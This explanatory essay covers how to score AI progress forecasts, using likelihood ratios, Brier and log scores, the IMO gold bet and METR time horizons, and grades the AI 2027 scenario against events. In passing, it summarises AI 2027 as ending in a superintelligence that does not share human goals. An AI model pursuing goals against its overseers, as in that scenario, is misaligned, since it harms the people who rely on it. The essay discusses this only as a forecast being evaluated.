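In July 2025, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad, solving five of the six problems within the 4.5-hour limit and scoring 35 points out of 42 (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The contest's coordinators marked the solutions. Willison (2025), in a post of the same title, reports that an OpenAI model earned the same score on the same five problems. Traders on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* at one point put the chance at 45%. Christiano had posted detailed terms there for conceding, which allowed no partial credit and no adjustments after the problems appeared. He later confirmed that the result was a yes.

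| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | −2.53 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | −1.83 |

Both forecasts scored much worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which earns a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.69. Their log scores differ by 0.69, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 16/8, or 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky. But even he thought failure was more likely, giving it a chance of 84%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, about 1.1 to 1 for Christiano.

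Christiano stated these stakes beforehand as one bit of credit if it happened and an eighth of a bit if it didn't. A bit is a factor of two. If Yudkowsky's 16% was correct, he could expect the question to provide 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about a twentieth of a bit, of evidence in his favor. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two forecasters' probabilities, so an event that surprises both of them may still be weak evidence for one over the other. If Christiano had said 1%, the gold medal would have counted 16 to 1 against him. Forecasts of 45% and 90% would also have given 2 to 1 on a yes, but 5.5 to 1 on a no, so they would have made a much better test.

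The factor of two is disputable. Christiano first suggested that Yudkowsky's opinion should then get twice the weight of his own. A commenter thought a factor of about 1.05 was more reasonable, because neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote. A deeper objection in the comments is that the bet compared a few hours' thought by each man, whereas people wanted to know whose picture of AI was right. This objection is persuasive because the likelihood ratio applies to the numbers the two stated. If each man's general view was compatible with anything from 5% to 25%, the medal is little evidence for one view over the other.

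Christiano also thought the question had little bearing on extrapolating trends, since the area had almost no trend to extrapolate. But he said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, doubling the odds, and his probability of a sudden "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%, multiplying the odds by 2.3.

He had also given a 4% probability to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem, which by his definition is usually the sixth. Both 2025 systems failed to solve it. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this, so the result can't shift the odds between them.

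### Results that depend on one another

One result is rarely enough, but the ratios from several results can be multiplied together only if the results are independent. The results of successive AI models are correlated. Suppose three models had each beaten the two trend lines by the same margins as Opus 4.6. Multiplying the three ratios would give 4.8 to 1 for the faster trend. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the three results carry only as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and the correct ratio is 2.2 to 1.

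Results within each measurement are also correlated. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and an AI model that fails one task in a family will often fail the others. The usual way of fitting horizons treats every attempt as independent, an assumption that Drew Nguyen and Fithian call "certainly wrong". They built a statistical model with shared effects for task families and extra correlation between repeated attempts at a task. Anyone who turns METR's raw results into a likelihood needs something similar, or the evidence will look much stronger than it is.

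One remedy is to have each side forecast one result at a time and update after each. Gneiting and Raftery credit Philip Dawid with the underlying identity, which is that the probability of a whole series is the product of the probability of each result given the earlier ones. In logarithms,

ln P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If the forecasts properly account for earlier results, their log scores can be added without counting anything twice. *Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score* (2017) points out that this is a special property of the log score, which gives the same total whether one scores the series step by step or all at once.

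Restarting the trend lines from the latest record makes each comparison less informative. If both lines restart from METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, they forecast 14.7 and 19.1 hours for a record sixty days later, and with σ at 0.5 the typical likelihood ratio is only 1.15. Restarting also carries any error in METR's estimate into the next forecast. The alternative is to state in advance how correlated the errors will be, which few people could do with confidence.

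Statisticians have also developed tests that need no model of the dependence. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, give an interval for the average difference between two forecasters' scores that stays valid however often people check it. Their method does not assume that conditions stay the same over time. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, offer a related test that people can stop at any time. This is useful for AI forecasts because people tend to check the score just after a striking new model appears. A likelihood ratio gives some of the same protection, because if one of the two models is true, the chance that the ratio against it ever reaches k is at most 1/k.

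These tests need a lot of data. Choe and Ramdas compared the probabilities that the website FiveThirtyEight and Las Vegas bookmakers gave for 25,165 baseball games. The bookmakers were better on average, but the interval showed this clearly only after about 10,000 games. Their main method also requires a score with fixed limits, so it suits the Brier score but needs changes for the log score. A test like this on record time horizons could run for decades without an answer unless one side's forecasts were far worse.

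### When both models are wrong

A likelihood ratio compares how well two models predicted the results, but it doesn't show whether either model is good. Neither model has to be true. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) uses the same log ratio to compare two forecasting systems without assuming that either is true. But converting the ratio into probabilities that add up to 100% does assume that one of the models is true. Ten independent results that each beat the trend lines by the same margins as Opus 4.6 would favor the faster trend by 188 to 1. All ten would also be above the faster trend's median, which would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening if its medians were calibrated. The ratio would strongly favor the faster trend even though both trends were bad models.

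Each model therefore needs its own check. A simple check is the probability the model gave to a result at least as high as the actual one. For Opus 4.6, this probability is 31% under the faster trend and 13% under the slower, so February's result gave no strong reason to reject either. For a result of 40 hours, the probabilities would be 0.2% and 0.02%, and the failure of both trends would matter much more than a ratio of 8 to 1 in favor of the faster one. If a model is calibrated, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many forecasts. The check works poorly with a handful of results, and it can show that a model fails but not what should replace it.

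A mixture handles this within the calculation by giving some of the starting probability to "something else", which needs its own distribution. Suppose that distribution is centred on 8 hours, midway between the two trends on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Model | Before | After 11.98 hours | After 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89-day doubling, σ = 0.5 | 40% | 56% | 14% |
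| 207-day doubling, σ = 0.5 | 40% | 33% | 2% |
| Something else, σ = 1.5 | 20% | 10% | 85% |

(The last two columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.) The actual result slightly lowers the weight on the broad alternative, while the imaginary one gives it nearly all the weight. However, the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of shape and starting weight. A win for the broad alternative also wouldn't help forecast the next model, though it would be a good reason to look for a third trend claim, perhaps one with a one-off jump.

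### Vague forecasts and extreme misses

The broad alternative scored well at 40 hours because it had ruled so little out. This is a general worry with probability scores, since a side that expects to be wrong can avoid losing heavily by stating a very wide spread. Doubling σ at most halves the probability density a forecast gives to a single result, and in the table of spreads it turned an 8-to-1 loss for the slower trend into a 6.9-to-1 win.

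Over many results, a strictly proper score does punish vagueness. If the true standard deviation is 0.5 and a forecaster states 1.0, the expected loss in log score is

ln(1.0/0.5) + 0.5²/(2 · 1.0²) − ½ = 0.32

per result. An honest rival with the same median would gain about 1.4 to 1 each time, and 24 to 1 after ten independent results. The opposite mistake costs more. A forecaster who states 0.5 when the truth is 1.0 loses 0.81 per result. In a short test, then, a cautious side gives up little, and the best defence is to make both sides publish their intervals beforehand. If one of them gives a 90% interval from 2 hours to 60, readers can see how little the claim commits to.

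Overconfidence can ruin a log score because the score has no lower limit. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability scores minus infinity if it happens and can never recover. A less extreme error can still decide a long contest. A model that wins nine questions by 1.5 to 1 each is ahead by 38 to 1, but a single loss at 93 to 1 puts it behind. In the weather study, the log score required more widening than any other score because the five runs occasionally agreed almost perfectly and were wrong.

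Whether the log score's harsher penalty for overconfidence is a fault depends on the use. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares the log and Brier scores for rare events and suggests that the harsher score may be right when a forecast triggers public alarms, since overconfidence could then lead to deaths. The Brier score depends on absolute differences, so it barely distinguishes small probabilities. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another 0.1%, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, while the likelihood ratio is 10 to 1. The Brier score would therefore miss much of the disagreement in disputes about unlikely jumps in AI capability.

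Gneiting and Raftery found the CRPS less sensitive to extreme cases and call it an attractive alternative. They also mention averaging the log scores after trimming the most extreme ones. Both methods give up the likelihood-ratio interpretation, and trimming may discard the result that ought to change people's minds.

A better precaution is for each side to mix a small share of a very broad distribution into its forecast before the result is known. Suppose both trend lines put 90% of their probability on the original distribution and 10% on one with the same median and a standard deviation of 2. For the actual Opus 4.6 result, the ratio falls only from 1.69 to 1.66. For a result of 40 hours, it falls from 8.0 to 1.8. That larger drop is appropriate if such a result would more likely mean a faulty measurement or a missing explanation than that the 89-day line is right. If someone believes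 the faster trend explains extreme results, the mixture understates the evidence for it, so the 10% should reflect how often that person expects their own model to fail.

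## Grading a published scenario against events: AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and their colleagues published in April 2025, contains enough numbers for readers to check it year by year. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Unreliable AI agents appear in mid-2025, OpenBrain trains a model that is very good at helping with AI research by the end of that year, and AI takes over much of the company's coding in early 2026. A "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. By the end of 2027, the scenario includes a superintelligence that does not share human goals.

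The numbers include a score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 and annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company at the end of that year. For 2026, they include revenue of $55 billion, a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and AI that makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast.

### The pace multiplier

The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, graded the scenario's first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The method is to write down a detailed trajectory, wait, and check whether events roughly follow it. If they do, the group estimates how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, then lengthens or shortens the rest of the timeline to match.

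The estimate for each quantity is a *pace multiplier*, where 1 means on schedule, 2 means twice as fast and 0.5 means half as fast. If a quantity should rise in a straight line, the multiplier is a simple proportion:

pace = actual change / predicted change

AI 2027 started SWE-bench Verified at 72%. The best score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, so

pace = (74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 = 0.19

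Measuring progress in log-odds, which accounts for the ceiling at 100%, would give 0.16. Counting doublings makes more sense for a quantity that grows by doubling.

The 0.19 is less reliable than it looks because "mid-2025" could mean June or August. One of the scenario's co-authors explained only after publication, in a comment under *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), that it meant the end of August. The comment came before that deadline, so the clarification did no harm, but a reader in April could not have known the rule.

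The score also depends on how many attempts the AI gets. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) counts results from models that make several attempts in parallel, which puts Opus 4.1 at 80% in August. The multiplier would then be 0.62, if the 72% starting score used a comparable method. The same post lists a score of 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September and calls the forecast "remarkably close".

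The result also depends on when the scenario is graded. By the end of 2025 the best score was about 81%, a gain of nine points in nine months. At the pace of AI 2027's straight line to August, it would have gained about 23 points, so the multiplier had doubled to 0.38. The median forecast for the end of the year in the survey that Epoch AI analysed was also too high, at 88%.

To turn a multiplier into a date, AI Futures Project divides the time that an event took in the scenario by the pace:

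new date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) / pace

Here 2025.25 is the start of April 2025. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The table shows when that year of progress would begin and end at several speeds.

| Pace | Start of the takeoff | End of the takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 0.90 | March 2027 | April 2028 |
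| 0.75 | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.58 | April 2028 | December 2029 |

The formula applies one speed to the whole scenario, including the period in which AI accelerates its own development. If AI has so far sped up research less than the scenario predicted, that feedback might also be weaker later, and stretching the whole timeline by the same factor would overestimate the speed of the last stage.

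AI Futures Project makes one adjustment of this kind. It expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow. Using a separate model to account for this, it moves the takeoff from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Cutting the pace from 0.65 to 0.55 would delay the start by about as much.

### The results for 2025

AI Futures Project found that, overall, the quantitative measures in AI 2027 had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation rose from $300 billion when AI 2027 came out to $500 billion in October 2025, but the scenario had companies worth that much in June.

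Computing power was mostly on schedule, although the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. It was very uncertain about this because companies disclose so little about training.

AI's effect on research speed, which AI Futures Project calls "uplift", was well below what AI 2027 predicted. Nobody observes uplift directly. A randomised trial by METR found that experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025, while Anthropic's technical staff later reported in a survey that AI roughly doubled their coding speed. Doubling coding speed would speed up AI research as a whole by much less, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run.

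Uplift scored low mostly because AI Futures Project revised its estimate of the starting point. In a comment on the grading, a member of the group explained that it had lowered its estimate for early 2025, and that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as the original early 2025 figure. The commenter thought this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

Revising the starting estimate can change the measured pace a lot. Suppose a forecaster thinks uplift is 1.15 and predicts it will reach 1.30, but later decides that it really rose from 1.05 to 1.15. Measured from the original starting value, uplift hasn't grown, so the pace is zero. Measured from the revised one, it rose by 0.10 instead of the predicted 0.15, a pace of 0.67. Zero is a fair grade for the forecast of the level, but 0.67 is a better guide to how fast uplift is growing, so a single pace multiplier can't serve both purposes.

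AI Futures Project judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on schedule. As predicted, computer-using assistants appeared but struggled to win many users, and coding agents became more independent. But the scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, while the real gap between the leading American companies seemed to be two months at most.

These judgements are harder to score. Some of the statements were already true in April 2025, as AI Futures Project acknowledges of its description of how companies train models to follow written principles. Others are vague enough to be read in different ways. A reader commenting on the grading took "frequently" updated models to mean roughly daily or weekly retraining, whereas the graders counted a faster succession of releases. Without a probability for each statement, or someone else's predictions for comparison,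 a high proportion of correct statements could mean either foresight or easy predictions.

### How the weighting changes the answer

The 65% figure is one of several possible averages. AI Futures Project graded 15 individual predictions, which had a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. It preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, depending on whether it used means or medians.

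The gap arises because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. If those seven averaged 0.9, the other eight must have averaged about 0.62 for the overall mean to be 0.75. AI Futures Project has a sensible reason for not letting computing power dominate, since most of its uncertainty is about how capable AI will be with a given amount of computing. Still, using 84% instead of 58% moves the start of the takeoff from April 2028 to April 2027. If the weights had been chosen in April 2025, no one would have to wonder whether the result influenced the method.

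AI Futures Project published its second grading in August 2026. It put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging, and used 75% as its working figure. Its list of posts showed no newer grading as of 24 November.

The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean progress sped up, because the list of predictions changed. In August, AI Futures Project dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and split its single estimate of uplift into one for public models and one for companies' internal models. Dropping the SWE-bench prediction alone could have noticeably raised the average. If 15 predictions average 0.75 and one of them is 0.19, the other 14 average 0.79. To measure a change in speed, the graders would have to calculate both figures from the same list of predictions.

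It made some sense to drop old predictions, because a missed score from mid-2025 is weak evidence of the pace in 2026. But without them, the August figure can't be used to grade the whole scenario. A forecaster who removes predictions once their dates have passed will gradually erase the record of early misses and successes.

In the August update, AI Futures Project also assessed the events in the story and thought the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The mid-2026 section was less accurate, since the Chinese government did not seem to have merged the country's AI projects and given priority to acquiring computing power. The scenario predicted a gap of about six months between the best American and Chinese models, and the actual gap was about seven. The largest numerical error concerned how prominent AI would be in public opinion, and AI Futures Project wondered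 whether it had picked a poor survey question.

### What the grades did to the forecasts

AI 2027 sets its takeoff in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median during the writing, but his median had moved to 2028 by publication. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027 in the story, was 2030. If we take the middle of each year and apply the rescaling formula backwards, the medians at publication correspond to a pace of about 0.60 for Kokotajlo and 0.37 for Lifland. A pace of 0.65 is therefore slower than the scenario, roughly what Kokotajlo expected and much faster than Lifland expected.

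Kokotajlo and Lifland nevertheless moved their forecasts later during 2025. When the first grading came out, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Simply rescaling the scenario's timeline would have put that milestone around the end of 2027, so they were clearly giving more weight to other evidence.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead published in April, revised the forecasts again, and by August they were slightly earlier. Coding would be automated in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo compared these dates with the results of three other methods, which extrapolate time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue. He found the agreement between them striking, but the grading moved his forecast by only one month.

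The agreement among the four methods is weaker evidence than it seems. The pace multiplier partly repeats the other three, because time horizons, uplift and revenue are among the quantities AI Futures Project grades. The same people also chose the parameters for all four methods. AI Futures Project says its forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, but may have favoured their existing views without realising it. It also says Lifland had seen the output of a simpler uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

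The August update also made the forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. This makes them easier to interpret as claims about technology but harder to score. If governments have restricted AI and coding is still not automated in 2030, a forecaster can argue that the condition failed. To prevent this, the forecasters would need to say in advance how much of a slowdown would cancel the forecast.

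### Two curves for the same forecast

The graders also had to decide which time-horizon forecast to grade. In April 2025, AI Futures Project published a graph of METR's 80% horizons with a curve rising through them. The caption said that each doubling of the horizon would be 15% easier than the last. In December, the group's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* disclosed that the code had instead made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier.

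A horizon that grows from 16 seconds to about 18 hours doubles 12 times, but the base-2 logarithm of its length in seconds doubles only twice, from 4 to 16. The mistaken curve rose faster in 2025 than the intended one, though both reached similar values at the start of 2027.

Neither curve came from the model that AI Futures Project had used to forecast superhuman coders. Lifland had drawn a simplified curve because he ran out of time to extract a proper one. For the response, the group took the model's simulations that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027 and picked the one that ran closest to the middle of that set.

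The grade depends on which curve is used for comparison. In the first grading, the 80% horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of the central simulation but 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. AI 2027 was therefore almost exactly right by the first comparison, but by the second it had predicted progress about one and a half times as fast as actual progress. AI Futures Project reported both figures and said that its newer model, if it had existed in April 2025, would have led to a grade between them.

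By the usual standard for registered forecasts, 0.66 should be the official grade, because readers saw the published curve and Alexander and Kokotajlo shared it online as AI 2027's prediction. The central simulation arguably represents the model better, and the model's code was public in April 2025, but nobody had singled out that simulation before the data came in. Its 1.04 is therefore closer to a test on held-out data than to a score for a dated forecast. AI Futures Project deserves credit for disclosing the error, and a smaller error could easily have gone unnoticed.

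The same problem may return when the predictions for the end of 2026 come due. The central simulation has an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by then, or roughly 120 hours at 40 hours a week. Lifland and his colleagues also adjusted a trajectory in the newer model by hand to match the speed of AI 2027, and that trajectory has a horizon of about a year, or roughly 2,000 hours. The two horizons are about four doublings apart, so anyone planning to grade the scenario in January should choose between them now.

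### titotal's critique

The most detailed criticism of the forecasting model came in June 2025 from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, who called the model "bad" and argued that its structure had little justification in theory or data.

One objection was to the superexponential curve, which had about 45% of the probability in AI Futures Project's original model. On this curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 4.5 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in January 2029. titotal pointed out that this date is the same whether the horizon starts at 15 minutes or a billionth of a second, which seems badly wrong because a forecast should depend on how capable AI is today.

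AI Futures Project replied that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling time, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This answers the objection in principle, since the two numbers can be changed together. But it also makes almost the entire forecast in this version depend on two parameters, the current doubling time and the rate at which it shrinks, and METR's data provide little evidence about the second.

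titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it described the past poorly. Part of the cause was a bug. The model assumed that AI was already making research about 1.1 times as fast and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast, and it had to fill in the values between. The code took the geometric mean of the two numbers, so halfway there research went about three times as fast:

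√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to do this with the gain over unassisted research, which is 0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The bug made AI in the model speed up its own development too early. Fixing it delayed the model's median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, together with a few smaller ones, moved the median under Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. AI Futures Project paid each critic $500.

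The group also conceded that it should have looked harder at the model's individual trajectories and at how well the model fit past data, and that it had combined the parts of its second, more complicated model badly. It accepted that one of its arguments for superexponential growth was flawed and the rest were underdeveloped, but it now thinks it should have given superexponential growth a probability higher than 45%. It rejected most of the other criticisms and denied that the model was bad.

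One of its reasons for expecting superexponential growth is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which no exponential curve reaches in finite time. Another is that long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these skills should improve at many long tasks together. These are reasonable arguments for acceleration at some point, but they don't show when it starts. Lifland's intuition is that the acceleration becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. If so, results measured in hours can't confirm or refute it, and a claim that the 2025 data supported a superexponential curve was premature.

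The two sides also disagreed about whether to forecast at all. titotal declined to offer an alternative model, arguing that precise yearly forecasts would encourage overconfidence. AI Futures Project answered that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. titotal later wrote a rival scenario, "Slopworld", but said it was not a forecast, so nobody can score it against AI 2027.

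titotal's most useful suggestion came after AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025. titotal wanted to see the model validated against data and noted that METR's plain exponential had held up for nearly a year, whereas AI 2027's superexponential growth had not. The exponential is simple, METR had published it before AI 2027 came out, and it gives a number for any date. It can therefore serve as the rival that neither side supplied.

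### Scoring AI 2027 against a rival

A pace multiplier compares events only with the scenario, not with rival forecasts. If events moved at 65% of the scenario's pace, any rival that forecast between 30% and 100% of that pace would have been closer on this aggregate measure. Someone who expected AI to stall would have done worse. The grade is good evidence against a stall in 2025, but it does little to show whether AI 2027's account of accelerating progress is better than an account of steady progress.

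The individual predictions are more informative. On SWE-bench Verified, AI 2027 missed by 10.5 percentage points, while a forecast that the score would stay at 72% would have missed by 2.5. The skill score is 1 − 10.5/2.5 = −3.2, so AI 2027 did much worse than a forecast of no change. It did well on revenue, missing by 0.15 doublings. A rival would have needed to forecast between $18 billion and $22 billion to match it.

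Time horizons offer the best test of the trend claim, because METR's exponential is available for comparison. The AI 2027 model began with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025. If we start METR's 207-day doubling from the same value on 1 April, it reaches 52 minutes by 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. On Naam's reading of METR's chart, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, which is 2.2 doublings higher. So titotal's praise for the plain exponential was out of date within months, at least for the version that doubles every seven months.

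This doesn't vindicate superexponential growth, because a steady exponential also comes close to the result. Going from 15 minutes to four hours takes four doublings, or one every 93 days, and a steady 89-day doubling would have given 4.5 hours. METR did not publish that rate until January 2026, but the original write-up of the AI 2027 model cited METR's finding that the horizon had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024–2025, so a fast exponential was available for comparison from the start. The 3.5-month rate gives 2.8 hours for April 2026, only half a doubling too low. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

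The end of 2026 will be a more demanding test. The table gives each forecast for the 80% horizon on 31 December 2026, with the exponential forecasts starting from 15 minutes on 1 April 2025.

| Forecast | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| 207-day doubling | 2.1 hours |
| 3.5-month doubling | 16 hours |
| 89-day doubling | 36 hours |
| AI 2027, central simulation | about 120 hours |
| AI 2027 speed, newer model | about 2,000 hours |

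A result above about 66 hours would favour the central simulation over the 89-day exponential. If both forecasts gave the natural logarithm of the horizon a standard deviation of 0.75, the typical likelihood ratio would be about 4. The ratio against the 3.5-month exponential would be about 37, but beating that forecast would show only that the horizon had been doubling in less than 3.5 months, which a steady 89-day trend would also explain.

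AI 2027 gives single numbers, so anyone who calculates a likelihood ratio for it has to add a spread. The forecasting model is better suited to this because it produced thousands of simulated futures with different parameters. The simulated horizons form a predictive distribution, and the share of them near the measured horizon gives the likelihood. This distribution includes the slower futures that Lifland and his colleagues also took seriously, so scoring it against an exponential with a stated error would test what they believed in April 2025. The published scenario could be tested separately by scoring only the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027.

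## What forecasters' track records show

A few people wrote AI 2027, but hundreds of others have also forecast AI progress, and their records might show whose views deserve trust. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, suggested this possibility. Its respondents expected AI to reach many milestones within ten years, so the outcomes would provide evidence about which of them were reliable. Most of that decade has passed, and several other groups have since collected and scored forecasts about AI.

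### A survey about 2025

The AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI later analysed, asked people for forecasts about the end of 2025. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), and respondents could skip any question. The table combines Epoch AI's results with the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome.

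| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
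| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | under 0.5% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Four of the five benchmark scores were above the median forecast. If the medians were calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of four or more would be (5 + 1)/32, or 19%, so this is very weak evidence that the respondents underestimated AI. On RE-Bench and FrontierMath, the score exceeded the median by so little that a slightly different set of problems could have reversed the result. The questions also weren't independent, since all five scores came from the same year's models.

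The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly an accident. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 24%, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was below 24%, so it was already too low before 2025 began. The median of later answers was around 10% too high. The median for the two groups combined was 40%, though neither group's own median was.

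The benchmark forecasts were still much better than a forecast of no change. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average and the no-change forecast missed by 40, which gives a skill score of 0.75. The survey didn't include a trend line as a rival, so we can't tell whether respondents did better than simple extrapolation.

The revenue forecast was 0.93 doublings too low. About half of that error came from the outdated starting figure. The respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion if they had started from Epoch AI's later estimate of $6.4 billion. That is still 0.48 doublings too low, because revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Only 58% of the respondents' intervals contained the outcome, but all 111 intervals were for the same number, so one surprise could explain the whole shortfall in coverage.

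The comparison between two groups of respondents matters more for disputes about AI timelines than any of these errors. One group expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and the other expected them later. On the benchmark questions, the first group's average score was −0.014 and the second's was 0.059, where higher is better. If the groups were equally good at forecasting, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time (p = 0.39). The gap is also tiny compared with the range of individual scores, from about −6 to 2.

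People with early timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. This made their forecasts more accurate on Cybench, where progress exceeded the median forecast, but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where progress fell below it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a similar pattern among its staff, who did well on Cybench but overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

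The same post remarks that one might "naively" conclude that human-level AI is on track for 2030, because that was the respondents' median date and their benchmark forecasts were about right. The word "naively" is needed because the same reasoning, applied to the scores of the people who expected human-level AI later, would show that it is on track for a later date.

### Experts and superforecasters

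The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected longer-range forecasts. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results.

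| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were closer on every row. Multiplying the four ratios favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but only if the events are independent. They are far from independent, because the same advances in language models drove all four. If their correlation is 0.5, the four rows provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, and the ratio falls to about 5 to 1. The results also badly surprised the experts, who had given each of the four less than a 50% chance.

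The AI experts' advantage may come less from understanding AI than from a general tendency of experts to expect fast progress in their own field. Climate experts in the same tournament expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The climate experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, by more than the superforecasters did. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

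Earlier contests had the opposite result, with superforecasters ahead of AI experts. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, had professional superforecasters predict scores on MATH and MMLU in 2021 and held a follow-up contest for 2023. Progress was faster than forecast both times, and AI experts underestimated it even more than the superforecasters did. So neither group has been consistently better at forecasting AI.

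Individual participants in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so their success is weak evidence of how they would do on AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly.

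The institute now runs a monthly panel of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, a design that the Forecasting Research Institute plans to continue for three years. In the round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast METR's longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year. It stood at 1.5 hours when the round opened. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. With more than seven months to go, the record had passed the public's median and almost reached the other two. (Naam's reading of METR's chart, about four hours, would put it above all three.)

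These medians are close to the 207-day doubling trend, which gives 3.5 hours by 31 December when started from 1.5 hours on 20 April. The 89-day doubling trend gives 10.9 hours from the same start. A final result above about 6.2 hours would therefore be closer to the faster trend than to the panel's medians.

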